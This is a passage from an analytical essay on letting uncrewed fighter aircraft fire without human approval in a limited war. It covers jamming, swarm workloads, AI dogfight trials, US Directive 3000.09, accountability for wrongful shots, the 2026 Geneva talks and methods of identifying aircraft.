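| 150 km to 50 km | 189 seconds | 111 seconds |
| 50 km to 10 km | 75 seconds | 44 seconds |
| Last 10 km | 19 seconds | 11 seconds |

At the lower speed, the aircraft close about 16 km while a commander takes 30 seconds to answer a request. At long range that leaves time to ask for more evidence, but in the last 10 km the aircraft would pass each other before the answer came. In the quarter of a second on which Byrnes built his argument, they close about 130 metres. That matters a great deal for aiming a gun or dodging a missile, but very little for deciding whether an aircraft 100 km away may be attacked.

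The table overstates the time available for human approval, however, because the danger begins when the enemy comes within missile range. If the enemy can shoot from 100 km, a patrol that detects it at 150 km has 94 seconds before it is at risk. Against a missile with the 200 km reach that Pakistani officials claimed for one shot in May 2025, the patrol would be in range before it detected the enemy. A pilot can gain time by turning away, but not while protecting a tanker or an island.

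Speed is also a better reason to let software fly than to let it choose targets. An aircraft can turn, jam the enemy's radar and release decoys without authority to kill. A person could select the opponent before the close fight begins and leave the aiming and timing to the software, an arrangement that the US directive on autonomous weapons still classes as semi-autonomous. This arrangement fails when an aircraft that nobody has assessed appears 5 km away and closes head-on. The person then has about nine seconds to decide, and Kendall is probably right that waiting for approval would lose the fight.

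### When the enemy jams the link

To approve a shot from a distance, a person has to receive evidence from the aircraft and send back an answer. A jammer interrupts this exchange by transmitting on the same frequencies, so the receiver can't pick out the real signal. A jammer closer to the aircraft than the controller has an advantage, because the strength of a radio signal in open air falls with the square of distance. If an uncrewed jet is 100 km from its controller and 20 km from a jammer of equal power, and its antenna receives equally well from both directions, the jamming arrives 25 times as strong as the controller's signal.

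Engineers can protect the radio link by aiming narrow beams, switching frequencies rapidly, or relaying messages through a closer aircraft. A link used for approval is also easier to protect than one used for remote piloting. A pilot on the ground needs a continuous, fast connection, and a brief break could end the mission, as three specialists point out in Aerospace America. A yes or no is short enough for a radio to repeat until one copy gets through. Sending the controller the evidence needed to decide takes more capacity, particularly if the controller wants an image as well as a radar track.

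Even when a data link works, transmitting can reveal the aircraft's position, so Byrnes wanted his FQ-X to be able to switch off its links during an engagement.

An air force has to decide in advance what an uncrewed aircraft should do when it loses communications. According to *Ready, Fire, Aim* (2025), by Browne, Harp and colleagues, US Air Force leaders said in early 2023 that their planned uncrewed fighters must be able to operate untethered, but by late 2024 they wanted them under tight control within line of sight. Kendall said then that an aircraft that lost communications would by default fly home, which "takes them out of the fight". Browne and colleagues think an enemy would exploit this default by jamming the links or by attacking the crewed jet that controls several uncrewed ones.

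Their criticism is sound for a war in which every aircraft counts. But in a limited war, a government might accept having a few aircraft out of the fight for an hour if the alternative is a shot it cannot stop. Jamming would also block news of a ceasefire, so letting the machine decide when communications fail would give it the most freedom when its information about the war is most out of date.

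Armed forces have faced this problem mainly in Ukraine. Hammes reported in 2023 that the country had ordered 200,000 drones for that year and trained 10,000 drone pilots, while both sides jammed each other heavily. Ukrainian crews flew lower, looked for gaps in the jamming and sought more autonomy for their drones, and Hammes called full autonomy the logical conclusion.

Practice in 2025 and 2026 has moved towards letting aircraft decide, but has generally not got that far. On many drones with onboard guidance, an operator still picks the target on a screen, and software then tracks it and steers the drone through the last stretch, where jamming is often worst. Developers have put similar guidance on small interceptors that chase Russian attack drones. The Russian and Ukrainian armies have also flown drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps a person in control without a radio signal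 that could be jammed. Claims that drones routinely choose their own targets are hard to verify.

The Ukrainian experience is good evidence that jamming creates demand for onboard autonomy, but much weaker evidence for letting a fighter aircraft choose whom to shoot. Software that follows a target selected by a person does roughly what a homing missile does. The interceptors mostly pursue uncrewed attackers over Ukrainian territory, where a mistake is far less likely to bring another state into the war than a mistake by a jet patrolling near a neutral country's airliners.

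### More aircraft than people to approve them

The argument from numbers is partly economic. Training a fighter pilot takes years and millions of dollars, and an Aerospace America article questions whether the United States could train enough of them for the large forces it expects to need against China. Cheap uncrewed jets would supply the numbers only if each did not need its own pilot. Hammes expects thousands of drones could soon be in the air at once, and says autonomy is the only practical way to use so many.

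Approving each shot becomes a bottleneck when a swarm is large. Suppose a swarm has 100 aircraft and each requests permission to fire once every five minutes. That makes 20 requests a minute, so a single controller would have three seconds for each. If assessing a request properly takes 30 seconds, the swarm needs ten controllers working without a break, and a swarm of 1,000 would need 100.

Real requests would also arrive in bursts. If the swarm met an enemy formation and made 40 requests at once, one person would need 20 minutes to clear them, and the encounter would be over by then. Adding controllers helps only if somebody divides the targets among them and the radio network can carry all the traffic. Giving the work to fighter pilots would be worse, since they have their own aircraft to fly. Hunt's *Welcome to the future of air combat* lists the need to avoid overloading pilots who control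 uncrewed wingmen as one of the pressures towards autonomy.

The calculation assumes one decision per shot, but under the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, a person can also approve a specific group of targets at once, however many aircraft and missiles the attack uses. The workload then depends on how many separate groups the enemy sends. If 100 uncrewed jets meet four intruders, a person has perhaps one decision to make.

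A single approval can cover a group of four aircraft while they stay together and all have the same status. If two turn back, or an unknown aircraft joins them, the approval may no longer apply, and the swarm has to request approval again or decide without it. Against hundreds of enemy drones arriving from many directions, a controller would have to approve whole categories of target, which is close to delegating the decision. The argument from numbers is therefore strong for a mass attack but weak for the small, politically sensitive encounters that are common when two governments are trying to contain a fight.

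### What the air combat tests measured

Kendall's condition that the machine must decide better than a person can be tested, at least partly. The best-known early result came in August 2020, when software won all five simulated matches against an experienced F-16 pilot in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials. The software had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe in training, as The Washington Times (2024) reported, and it could aim its cannon with superhuman accuracy from angles that seemed impossible. According to Browne and colleagues, it also received its opponent's exact position, speed and direction, which the pilot did not. The trials tested manoeuvre and aim against an enemy whose identity and location were never in doubt.

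DARPA then moved the work into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. It made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) says the two pilots aboard never had to take over. In September 2023 it fought a crewed F-16, first defensively, then offensively and nose to nose. Edwards Air Force Base gives the closest approach as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was the closing speed, about 536 metres a second, the aircraft would have covered the remaining distance in little more than one second.

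DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory did not disclose who won. Kendall flew in the X-62A in May 2024 and described a roughly even contest with a pilot who had 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience, according to Defense One's *AI-powered F-16 impresses ride-along SECAF in dogfight*. The software controlled only parts of these flights. Browne and colleagues found that it could not take off, fly to the test area, set up the fight or land by itself, and that the opposing aircraft continuously sent it high-quality data on that aircraft's position. After Browne and colleagues asked about a press release that overstated what the software did, the Air Force corrected it.

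The X-62A's software kept to the training rules, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. Kendall recalled in 2026 that whenever the dogfight reached the 10,000-foot floor, the software pulled the aircraft up and then resumed the manoeuvre. This is good evidence that software can respect a fixed boundary during a fight, which many American pilots did not do at the Yalu. However, the floor was a known altitude that required no interpretation.

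European tests then moved to longer range. On 28 May and 3 June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew a Gripen E fighter controlled by Centaur, software from the German company Helsing, with a safety pilot ready to take over. Helsing trains Centaur in simulation through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and "self-play", or practice against versions of itself (Helsing, 2025). The company claims that 24 hours of this training can provide decades of virtual experience.

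By the third flight, Centaur faced a crewed Gripen D beyond visual range. According to TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025), the organisers varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and in some runs cut off the data from command and control. Centaur flew the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire a simulated missile. The flights therefore tested its tactics, its timing of a shot and, to some extent, its tolerance of lost data. The head of Saab's Gripen business said that the pilot remained in command of the aircraft.

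Tests of the X-62A in April 2026 partly addressed the complaint that opponents had been giving away their positions. The aircraft carried an infrared sensor that tracked a crewed T-38 jet by its heat, and its software used that live data to steer into position. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Using live data was a significant advance because tests of such aircraft typically rely on simulated sensor inputs, as New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains. But the software only had to reach a position from which it could engage a known practice target.

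Progress since then has been quick. In July 2026 DARPA announced that software was flying a converted standard F-16 under human supervision, and an uncrewed American fighter launched a live air-to-air missile, according to Udinmwen's *New CCA aircraft could reshape how pilots conduct air missions* (2026). In September Centaur repeatedly beat two former air force pilots in a simulator that Helsing was demonstrating to a German minister, according to dpa-AFX's *Helsing-Drohnenjet schlägt im Simulator echte Piloten*. The conditions of this company demonstration were not published, so it is weak evidence of how often Centaur would win elsewhere. In November Saab announced that it had flown its own software on a Gripen E in long-range combat scenarios, according to Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*.

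None of the published accounts describes a test of restraint under political limits. They mention no airliner crossing the area, no border that the opponent could retreat behind, and no order to stop halfway through. The organisers had decided beforehand that the other aircraft was the opponent. In Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*, Saab's head of advanced programmes, Peter Nilsson, said that the company trains decisions as well as manoeuvres, including behaviour under uncertainty and changing context. That training could become relevant to restraint, but for now the tests support the claim that software can fight well once someone has decided that there should be a fight.

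People close to the work are cautious even about software's ability to fight. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed DARPA's programme, said in July 2026 that many hard questions remained about how far commanders could trust combat software in the confusion of modern war (DARPA, 2026). Browne wrote *Ready, Fire, Aim* with colleagues including Lieutenant Colonel Michael W. Byrnes, apparently the captain who wrote *Nightfall* eleven years earlier. The paper argues that software cannot yet make sense of conflicting sensor data, that peacetime cannot supply enough realistic training data, and that simple deception can defeat the software. The 2026 intercepts weaken the first objection a little, since the software coped with a live sensor, but they involved a single cooperative jet in Californian airspace rather than a contested battle.

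### Limited war and the war that might follow

The case for delegation is strongest where most unknown aircraft are hostile, the enemy is close, and losing the battle would be worse than shooting down the wrong aircraft. These conditions are typical of all-out war. Many encounters in a limited war are slower. Over Syria in 2017, officers had about two hours between the first clash on the ground and the arrival of the Su-22, and several more minutes to warn it. An intruder testing a boundary may fly the same route for days before anyone has to decide whether to fire.

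Hammes argues for autonomy in a large conventional war with thousands of drones in the air. He accepts that it was right to keep autonomous weapons out of the long American campaign of drone strikes against individuals, when analysts, lawyers and senior officers had days or weeks to consider each strike, and that it will remain right under such conditions.

A rough calculation shows the difference between the two kinds of war. Let *p* be the probability that an approaching aircraft is about to attack, *L* the harm from losing one's own aircraft, and *E* the harm from shooting down an aircraft that was not about to attack. If holding fire means being hit by any real attacker, firing makes sense when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *E*. If *L* and *E* are equal, *p* has to exceed 50 per cent. If a wrong shot could widen the war and is 100 times as harmful as losing one's own aircraft,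 *p* has to exceed 99 per cent.

No government can reliably quantify these losses, and a real pilot has more than two options. But the comparison shows why the owner of an uncrewed jet can wait longer for certainty, which advocates of uncrewed fighters tend to miss. Losing the jet is less serious because nobody is aboard. This benefit disappears if the jet is protecting people, because waiting then puts their lives at risk.

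Combat in a limited war can also be fast. A pilot who came under missile attack in the battle between India and Pakistan in May 2025 had no more time to react than one in a world war. The relevant distinction is whether an encounter leaves time for a decision, and a limited war can contain both kinds.

Proponents also argue that the enemy may not keep the war limited, and that an air force cannot quickly buy a second fleet if the restrictions collapse. Kendall warned that adversaries may use autonomous weapons without much concern for collateral damage, because doing so gives them an operational advantage. Three other American authors, Brecher, Niemi and Hill, claimed that legal and ethical constraints on such weapons put US forces at risk of "a decisive military disadvantage". A reply in War on the Rocks called this a false choice between values and military relevance, and pointed out that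 US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

The proponents are right that a government has to prepare for a wider war. That justifies owning aircraft that can fire without approval, and perhaps practising with them in that mode, but not letting them fire without approval on the first day of a limited war. Aerospace America describes how the US Air Force has considered aircraft whose autonomy a commander could adjust, so the same jet could need approval for each shot in one war and act more freely in another.

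Such a setting is useful only if the air force pays for enough protected radio links and trained controllers. Without them, its aircraft will be able to fight only in the freer mode, whatever the government wants. If the air force relies on the restricted mode for too long, an enemy that widens the war with a surprise attack may destroy many aircraft while they wait for permission. Somebody must therefore have the authority to change the setting and be able to reach the aircraft before the enemy jams the link.

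## The case for setting the limits before launch

A commander who cannot count on the radio link can still set limits before take-off and leave the aircraft to choose its own targets within them. In the island war, A's commander might send up four uncrewed jets with an order like this:

- Patrol a box 80 km by 60 km inside the zone from 06:00 to 06:40.
- Attack only B's combat aircraft, and only when two independent kinds of evidence agree.
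- Fire no more than six missiles in all.
- Hold fire if an unidentified aircraft comes within 10 km of the target.
- Stop at the edge of the box, when the time runs out, or on recall.

Nobody approves individual shots, but the commander uses that morning's news to decide before launch which kinds of shots to allow. The jets can therefore still fire when their communications are jammed, and a hundred of them need no more approvals than four. They would also stay inside the area the commander set, whereas some American pilots in the Korean War crossed the Yalu against orders. The drawback is that the information behind the commander's judgement gets older with every minute of the flight.

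### From the homing missile to the hunting aircraft

The best argument for this arrangement starts from the homing missile, which already guides itself through the last stage of an attack. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) extends the argument to two imagined weapons. He is a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the American policy on autonomous weapons in 2023. The first weapon is a missile that a pilot launches where jamming has cut communications. It looks for a target with image-recognition software, and nobody can call it back. The second is a later model of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), the US Air Force's uncrewed jet, with orders to attack enemy bombers in an active war zone and to fire whenever it identifies one. Horowitz calls the second case harder, but thinks a commander has still authorised the force and still answers for it.

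Self-guiding missiles are a good reply to anyone who thinks a person must control an attack until the moment of impact, because they have never met that standard. They prove less about the choice of target. Deptula's comparison with missiles was weak for the same reason, because a pilot has normally chosen the missile's target, while the commander who sends out Horowitz's jet has never seen any of the bombers. The jet also lengthens the time between the human decision and the hit. A missile averaging 900 metres a second covers 50 km in under a minute, but an uncrewed jet may search for hours. The use of such missiles therefore shows that air forces accept some delegation, but not how much a government should accept in a limited war.

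Horowitz's rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to use an autonomous weapon without weakening accountability. He expects software to recognise ships and planes more reliably than it can judge whether a person is a combatant, and he thinks an autonomous tank would need close oversight. Air combat over open sea is about as clean as war gets, but political limits make it messier because airliners keep flying, neutral patrols come to watch, and an enemy bomber may be a permitted target on one side of a line but not on the other.

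### When the facts change after take-off

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, describes a problem that can arise after launch. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, they arguably break the chain of human judgement behind the attack. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be accountable for an unlawful strike.

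Aircraft scatter much faster than tanks. At 265 metres a second, a flight of fighters covers about 320 km in 20 minutes. In that time, the fighters can leave the box and land while other aircraft take their place.

Political facts go out of date as well. Suppose the facts that matter to an order, such as a ceasefire or a new instruction from the capital, change at random, on average once every *T* hours. The probability that at least one has changed in the *t* hours after the order is 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*).

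| Time since the order | One change a day on average | One change every four hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.07% | 0.4% |
| 20 minutes | 1.4% | 8% |
| 2 hours | 8% | 39% |
| 8 hours | 28% | 86% |

Commanders have a reason to keep orders in force for less time when a crisis speeds up. If the political situation changes every four hours, a 20-minute patrol carries the same risk of a change during the patrol as a two-hour patrol on a day with one change. These rates are invented, and many changes would not make a shot wrong.

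The government's ability to stop an attack also depends heavily on how engineers build the stop. If the aircraft may fire until it receives a recall, an enemy who jams the link also blocks the recall. If its permission lapses every ten minutes unless a controller renews it, jamming can only disarm the aircraft. The renewal can be a very short coded message, but the code has to change each time so that the enemy can't record and replay it. Like the default of flying home when the link fails, expiring permission gives up some fighting power to avoid a shot that nobody can stop. A shorter interval gives the government more political control but reduces fighting power further.

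Stopping conditions cover only the changes that someone anticipated. Under A's order, the jets would attack the damaged fighter that drifts into the zone during ceasefire talks, unless a recall reached them in time.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy already contains much of this approach. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service, and updated it in January 2023. Under the 2023 text, a weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request further instructions. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), published by the department's own news service, reports that the people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the applicable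 rules of engagement.

The directive's general standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz explains this as an informed human decision before the use of force. The directive does not contain the words "human in the loop", and he writes that the drafters omitted them deliberately. It bans no type of autonomous weapon and does not regulate research, prototypes or experiments.

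Nobody has defined "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats at the United Nations defended the vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon and the setting. That is defensible as drafting, but it means two officers could read the same words and one could send a jet out for 20 minutes while the other sent the same jet out for eight hours.

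The firmer requirements concern the weapon itself. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the system under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Lawyers must confirm that forces can use it lawfully. Some autonomous weapons also need senior officials' approval twice, before formal development and again before they enter service. In the 2023 text, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

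Systems that defend bases and ships are exempt from the extra approvals. Horowitz's example is the Phalanx gun, which US Navy crews have recently used against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. A commander authorises its use, and an operator switches it to automatic when more threats arrive than a person can handle. An uncrewed jet hunting over the island is not exempt, so it would need both approvals.

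Even a thorough review can't establish years in advance whether particular limits will be sensible on the day, though it can establish whether the jet stays within them. The commander who writes the order must judge whether they are sensible, and the directive gives little guidance on how long the order may last, how wide an area it may cover or how close to a border that area may come.

Officials add to the confusion by describing the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator had "always been in the loop". Horowitz had already explained how such statements arise. Somebody always approves the mission and sends the forces, so in that broad sense a human is in the loop of every operation, even if nobody approves each shot.

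### Missile shots under a stricter rule

The US Air Force has promised more for its first uncrewed fighters than the directive requires. In July 2026 it announced that a YFQ-44A, built by the American company Anduril, had fired an AIM-120 missile over the Mojave Desert. The official release, DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator will decide to release them.

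In the same release, General Dale White, who oversees major weapon programmes, says the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the pilot picks the target and orders the shot, and software then handles the position, timing and launch, but they are harder to reconcile if the "parameters" describe a kind of target. A small change in what a pilot may define would turn the stricter rule into an order like A's, with no visible change to the aircraft.

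*YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that a General Atomics YFQ-42A fired the same type of missile in November from an internal weapons bay, which helps the jet stay hard to detect. The Air Force said earlier flights had checked the data link and confirmed that the aircraft carried out its operator's commands precisely. Rogoway does not say who authorised this shot, but the promise made in July covered the whole programme.

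Both American missiles flew at digital targets, as Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, confirms for the November test. The shots therefore tested whether the aircraft, link and missile work together, and no software had to tell an enemy from a bystander.

Turkey and Australia had already fired at real target drones from uncrewed aircraft. In November 2025 Turkey's Kızılelma, a jet made by Baykar, tracked a jet-powered drone with its own radar and shot it down with a Turkish radar-guided missile. Public accounts focused on the radar and the missile and gave little detail about who authorised the launch. In December 2025 Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, made by Boeing, destroyed a target drone with an AIM-120. An F/A-18F fighter tracked the drone and shared the data, and an operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft authorised the MQ-28 to fire. The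 Australian test divided the work in the same way as the island case.

Of the four tests, the Australian one comes closest to showing how a human might approve each shot in practice, although nobody was jamming the link. None shows an aircraft choosing among targets within limits set before launch. The US Air Force wants at least 500 of its first CCAs by 2032, according to Rogoway, so the rule on who may fire will soon apply to a sizeable force. Policy can also be the only thing that stops such a weapon from attacking without human approval. Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius drones can run a whole attack by themselves but, according to the company's chief executive in 2023, wait for an operator's decision before they strike.

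### American policy in 2026

The directive may change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI, in which he ordered the Pentagon to review and update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to what the Pentagon requires.

Congress took up the subject in the same week. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the version of the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation act that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. It largely follows a bill from the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and takes substantial parts from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Subhas Subramanyam. The committee wanted the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology. It also wanted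 to write the directive's review process into law, and to require that every system:

- allow human supervision and include a way to intervene or stop it;
- have a fail-safe that lets a person take manual control;
- keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
- comply with international law and the rules of engagement.

The committee's text, as Liang summarises it, does not settle what the demand for supervision would require when an aircraft is out of radio contact. If the law required only that the equipment be on board, a commander could still send A's jets into a jammed zone. But if a person had to be able to intervene throughout the flight, those jets would have to stop shooting when the link failed, and American forces could no longer rely on limits set before launch where they need them most.

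The House Armed Services Committee approved a simpler version on 5 June. It would direct the Pentagon to update its own policy and leave most of the detail to officials. Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would pass Congress, and committee drafts often change before they become law.

The Pentagon is reorganising to use more of these weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for its initial capability, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). According to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass the legislation he wanted. The milestones Vincent reports cover careers, legal authorities and the choice of a commander, but not when a machine may fire.

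### What China and Britain have said they will accept

In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it identified by five features: they can kill, they run without human control for the whole task, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Many readers take the list to mean that a weapon must have all five. Under that reading, the proposal would ban hardly any real weapons, and would not ban a jet that could be recalled.

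The same paper described "acceptable" weapons as ones that remain under human control and that people can suspend at any time. A jet that keeps fighting after losing its link would fail that condition. A's jets are therefore neither clearly forbidden nor clearly acceptable under China's paper once the jamming starts.

Britain's policy more directly allows for limits set before launch. In its 2022 policy statement on AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepted that this might mean real-time supervision or control through the operating limits that people set for the system. A's order would arguably meet this standard. "Context-appropriate" gives officials about as much room for interpretation as the American word "appropriate".

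### Who answers for a wrongful shot

Suppose one of A's jets shoots down a neutral country's patrol aircraft at 06:30, half an hour after the commander's order took effect. Lawyers could try to hold any of four parties responsible.

The commander is responsible for the decision to use the weapon. If the commander knew that neutral patrols crossed the box every morning, or ignored test results showing that the software confused the two types of aircraft, a court could treat the order as an offence. If the commander checked the traffic and relied on a properly tested jet, the shot may be a tragic mistake rather than a crime, as it may be when a human pilot makes an honest and reasonable error.

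An operator may have loaded the wrong boundary or ignored a warning. But limits set before launch are meant to work without anyone watching, so perhaps no operator could have prevented the shot.

The developer could be blamed for a defect that it hid or should have found, but in practice American law protects weapons makers well. After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard, relatives sued the United States and companies that had built the ship's Aegis air defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because the law bars such claims over combat in wartime. Developers may also try to restrict in advance how their products are used. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Liang writes that the Pentagon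 responded with "unprecedented coercive actions".

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not any individual is guilty. This responsibility matters most for keeping a war limited, because the neutral government will want an explanation, compensation and some assurance that it won't happen again. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. That was almost eight years after the airliner was shot down, and a crisis over the island would require a settlement much sooner.

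Some philosophers think the individuals' share of responsibility can disappear. Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of this argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that a war is just only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it. In his view, programmers cannot fairly answer for choices they could not predict, or commanders for choices they did not control, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that using a weapon that makes such choices is wrong. Campaigners make a related claim, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) lists the "erosion of accountability" among the dangers of autonomous weapons.

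Defenders of autonomy such as Hammes and Horowitz, along with the official who spoke to NOTUS, reply that responsibility stays with the people who send the weapon out. The better legal basis for this reply is the commander's own act of launching the weapon, because the law already covers a gunner who carelessly shells the wrong village. The doctrine of command responsibility is an awkward basis. It makes commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish, but a jet has no guilty mind and so can't commit a crime for the commander to prevent.

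On that basis, much of Sparrow's responsibility gap disappears when the limits are tight. A commander who sends a well-tested autonomous jet into a small area for 40 minutes can foresee most of what it might do, and can fairly answer for accepting the risk. The gap grows with the area and the time, because the commander can foresee less. It also remains for mistakes that nobody could reasonably have expected. Human pilots make such mistakes too, but investigators can ask a pilot what he saw and why he fired, while with an autonomous jet they have only its recordings. The Senate committee's demand for records of target selection is therefore one of the more useful items on its list.

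### The Geneva conference of November 2026

A treaty could settle some of this for every country that joined it. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. Its review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended before dawn on 21 November.

The members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons within two years. A group of government experts will draft it and report in 2028. The members have not decided what legal force it will have. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts will recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding agreement was still possible.

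Most governments had wanted more than an extension of the talks. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a set of rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

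*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the text changed on the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account is the most detailed. At about two in the morning, the draft still had the members "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

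Russia was the main obstacle to binding rules. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines. Two European Union diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a mixture of binding and voluntary provisions. Several of the reluctant governments are building or testing uncrewed fighters, which gives them a reason to avoid a rule before they know what their aircraft can do.

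The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026). It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The restrictions in its 2021 position would cover the kinds of target and the duration, area and scale of use, much as A's order does. It also asked for effective human supervision and the ability to intervene in time, which nobody can provide for an aircraft whose link the enemy has cut.

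Supporters of a treaty can now wait for the experts or negotiate somewhere else. In October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. A treaty outside the convention would bypass Russia's objection, but the governments most likely to fly armed uncrewed jets against each other could decline to sign it.

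## Whether a machine can identify the right aircraft

Under the order from state A's commander, the four jets may attack only B's combat aircraft, and only when two independent kinds of evidence agree. This protects neutrals only if the jets can tell B's fighters from airliners, foreign patrols and A's own aircraft. Aircrews have worked on this problem with radio, radar and their own eyes since the Second World War, and their record is a standard for judging the software.

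### What each kind of evidence proves

The coded challenge that A's pilot sent over the island is the oldest electronic method, identification friend or foe (IFF). A radio device called a transponder answers it automatically. A correct answer is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. CSBA's *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat*, a 2015 study by John Stillion for a Washington think tank, notes that a friendly aircraft also stays silent if its equipment fails, it has battle damage or somebody has loaded the wrong code. An airliner can't give the military answer either. It normally broadcasts its identity and position for air traffic control, but the broadcast isn't encrypted, so a fighter could imitate it.

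An enemy aircraft's own transponder provides better evidence that it is hostile. Israel recovered Soviet-made transponders from MiGs it shot down in 1967, and the US Air Force used them to build Combat Tree, a device that detected the MiGs' replies to their own ground radars or triggered those replies itself. By 1971 some American F-4D fighters carried it. According to Stillion, they could identify a MiG at about 110 km, three times the distance at which their radar could detect one. An enemy pilot can defeat the method by switching the transponder off.

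An aircraft's radar transmissions can also help identify it. Each type of radar has characteristic frequencies and pulse patterns, which a receiver can compare with a stored library. A match shows the type of radar but not whose aircraft is carrying it, since manufacturers export the same radar to many countries. If the pilot leaves the radar off, the receiver has nothing to compare.

A fighter's radar can sometimes recognise the type of aircraft it is tracking. When the beam reaches the spinning blades inside a jet engine, the echo has a pattern that depends on the number and speed of the blades, and a computer compares this pattern with those of known engines. Engineers call this non-cooperative target recognition, because the other aircraft doesn't have to answer. It works only if the blades are visible to the radar, and because it identifies only the engine, it can't distinguish between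 two countries' aircraft of the same type. Russia and Ukraine both fly the Su-27, and in 1991 Iraq and France both flew the Mirage F1.

A controller who has watched an aircraft take off from an enemy fighter base and tracked it on radar without a break has good evidence of whose it is. If two tracks cross, or one disappears behind a mountain, the controller may confuse one aircraft with another. Some airfields also serve both airliners and fighters, as Bandar Abbas did when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from there in 1988.

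Sight remains the most persuasive evidence, but it works only at short range. Stillion calculates that a pilot who hasn't been told where to look has less than an even chance of spotting an approaching aircraft until it is within about 3.5 to 5 km. Darkness and cloud can make sight useless. The shape of an aircraft also doesn't reveal what it is doing. In September 1983 the Soviet pilot Gennadi Osipovich flew close enough to Korean Air Lines Flight 007 to see its rows of windows, and he later said he had known it was a civilian type. He shot it down on orders, killing 269 people, and explained that a civilian aircraft is easy to convert to military use.

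### Why the rules ask for two indications

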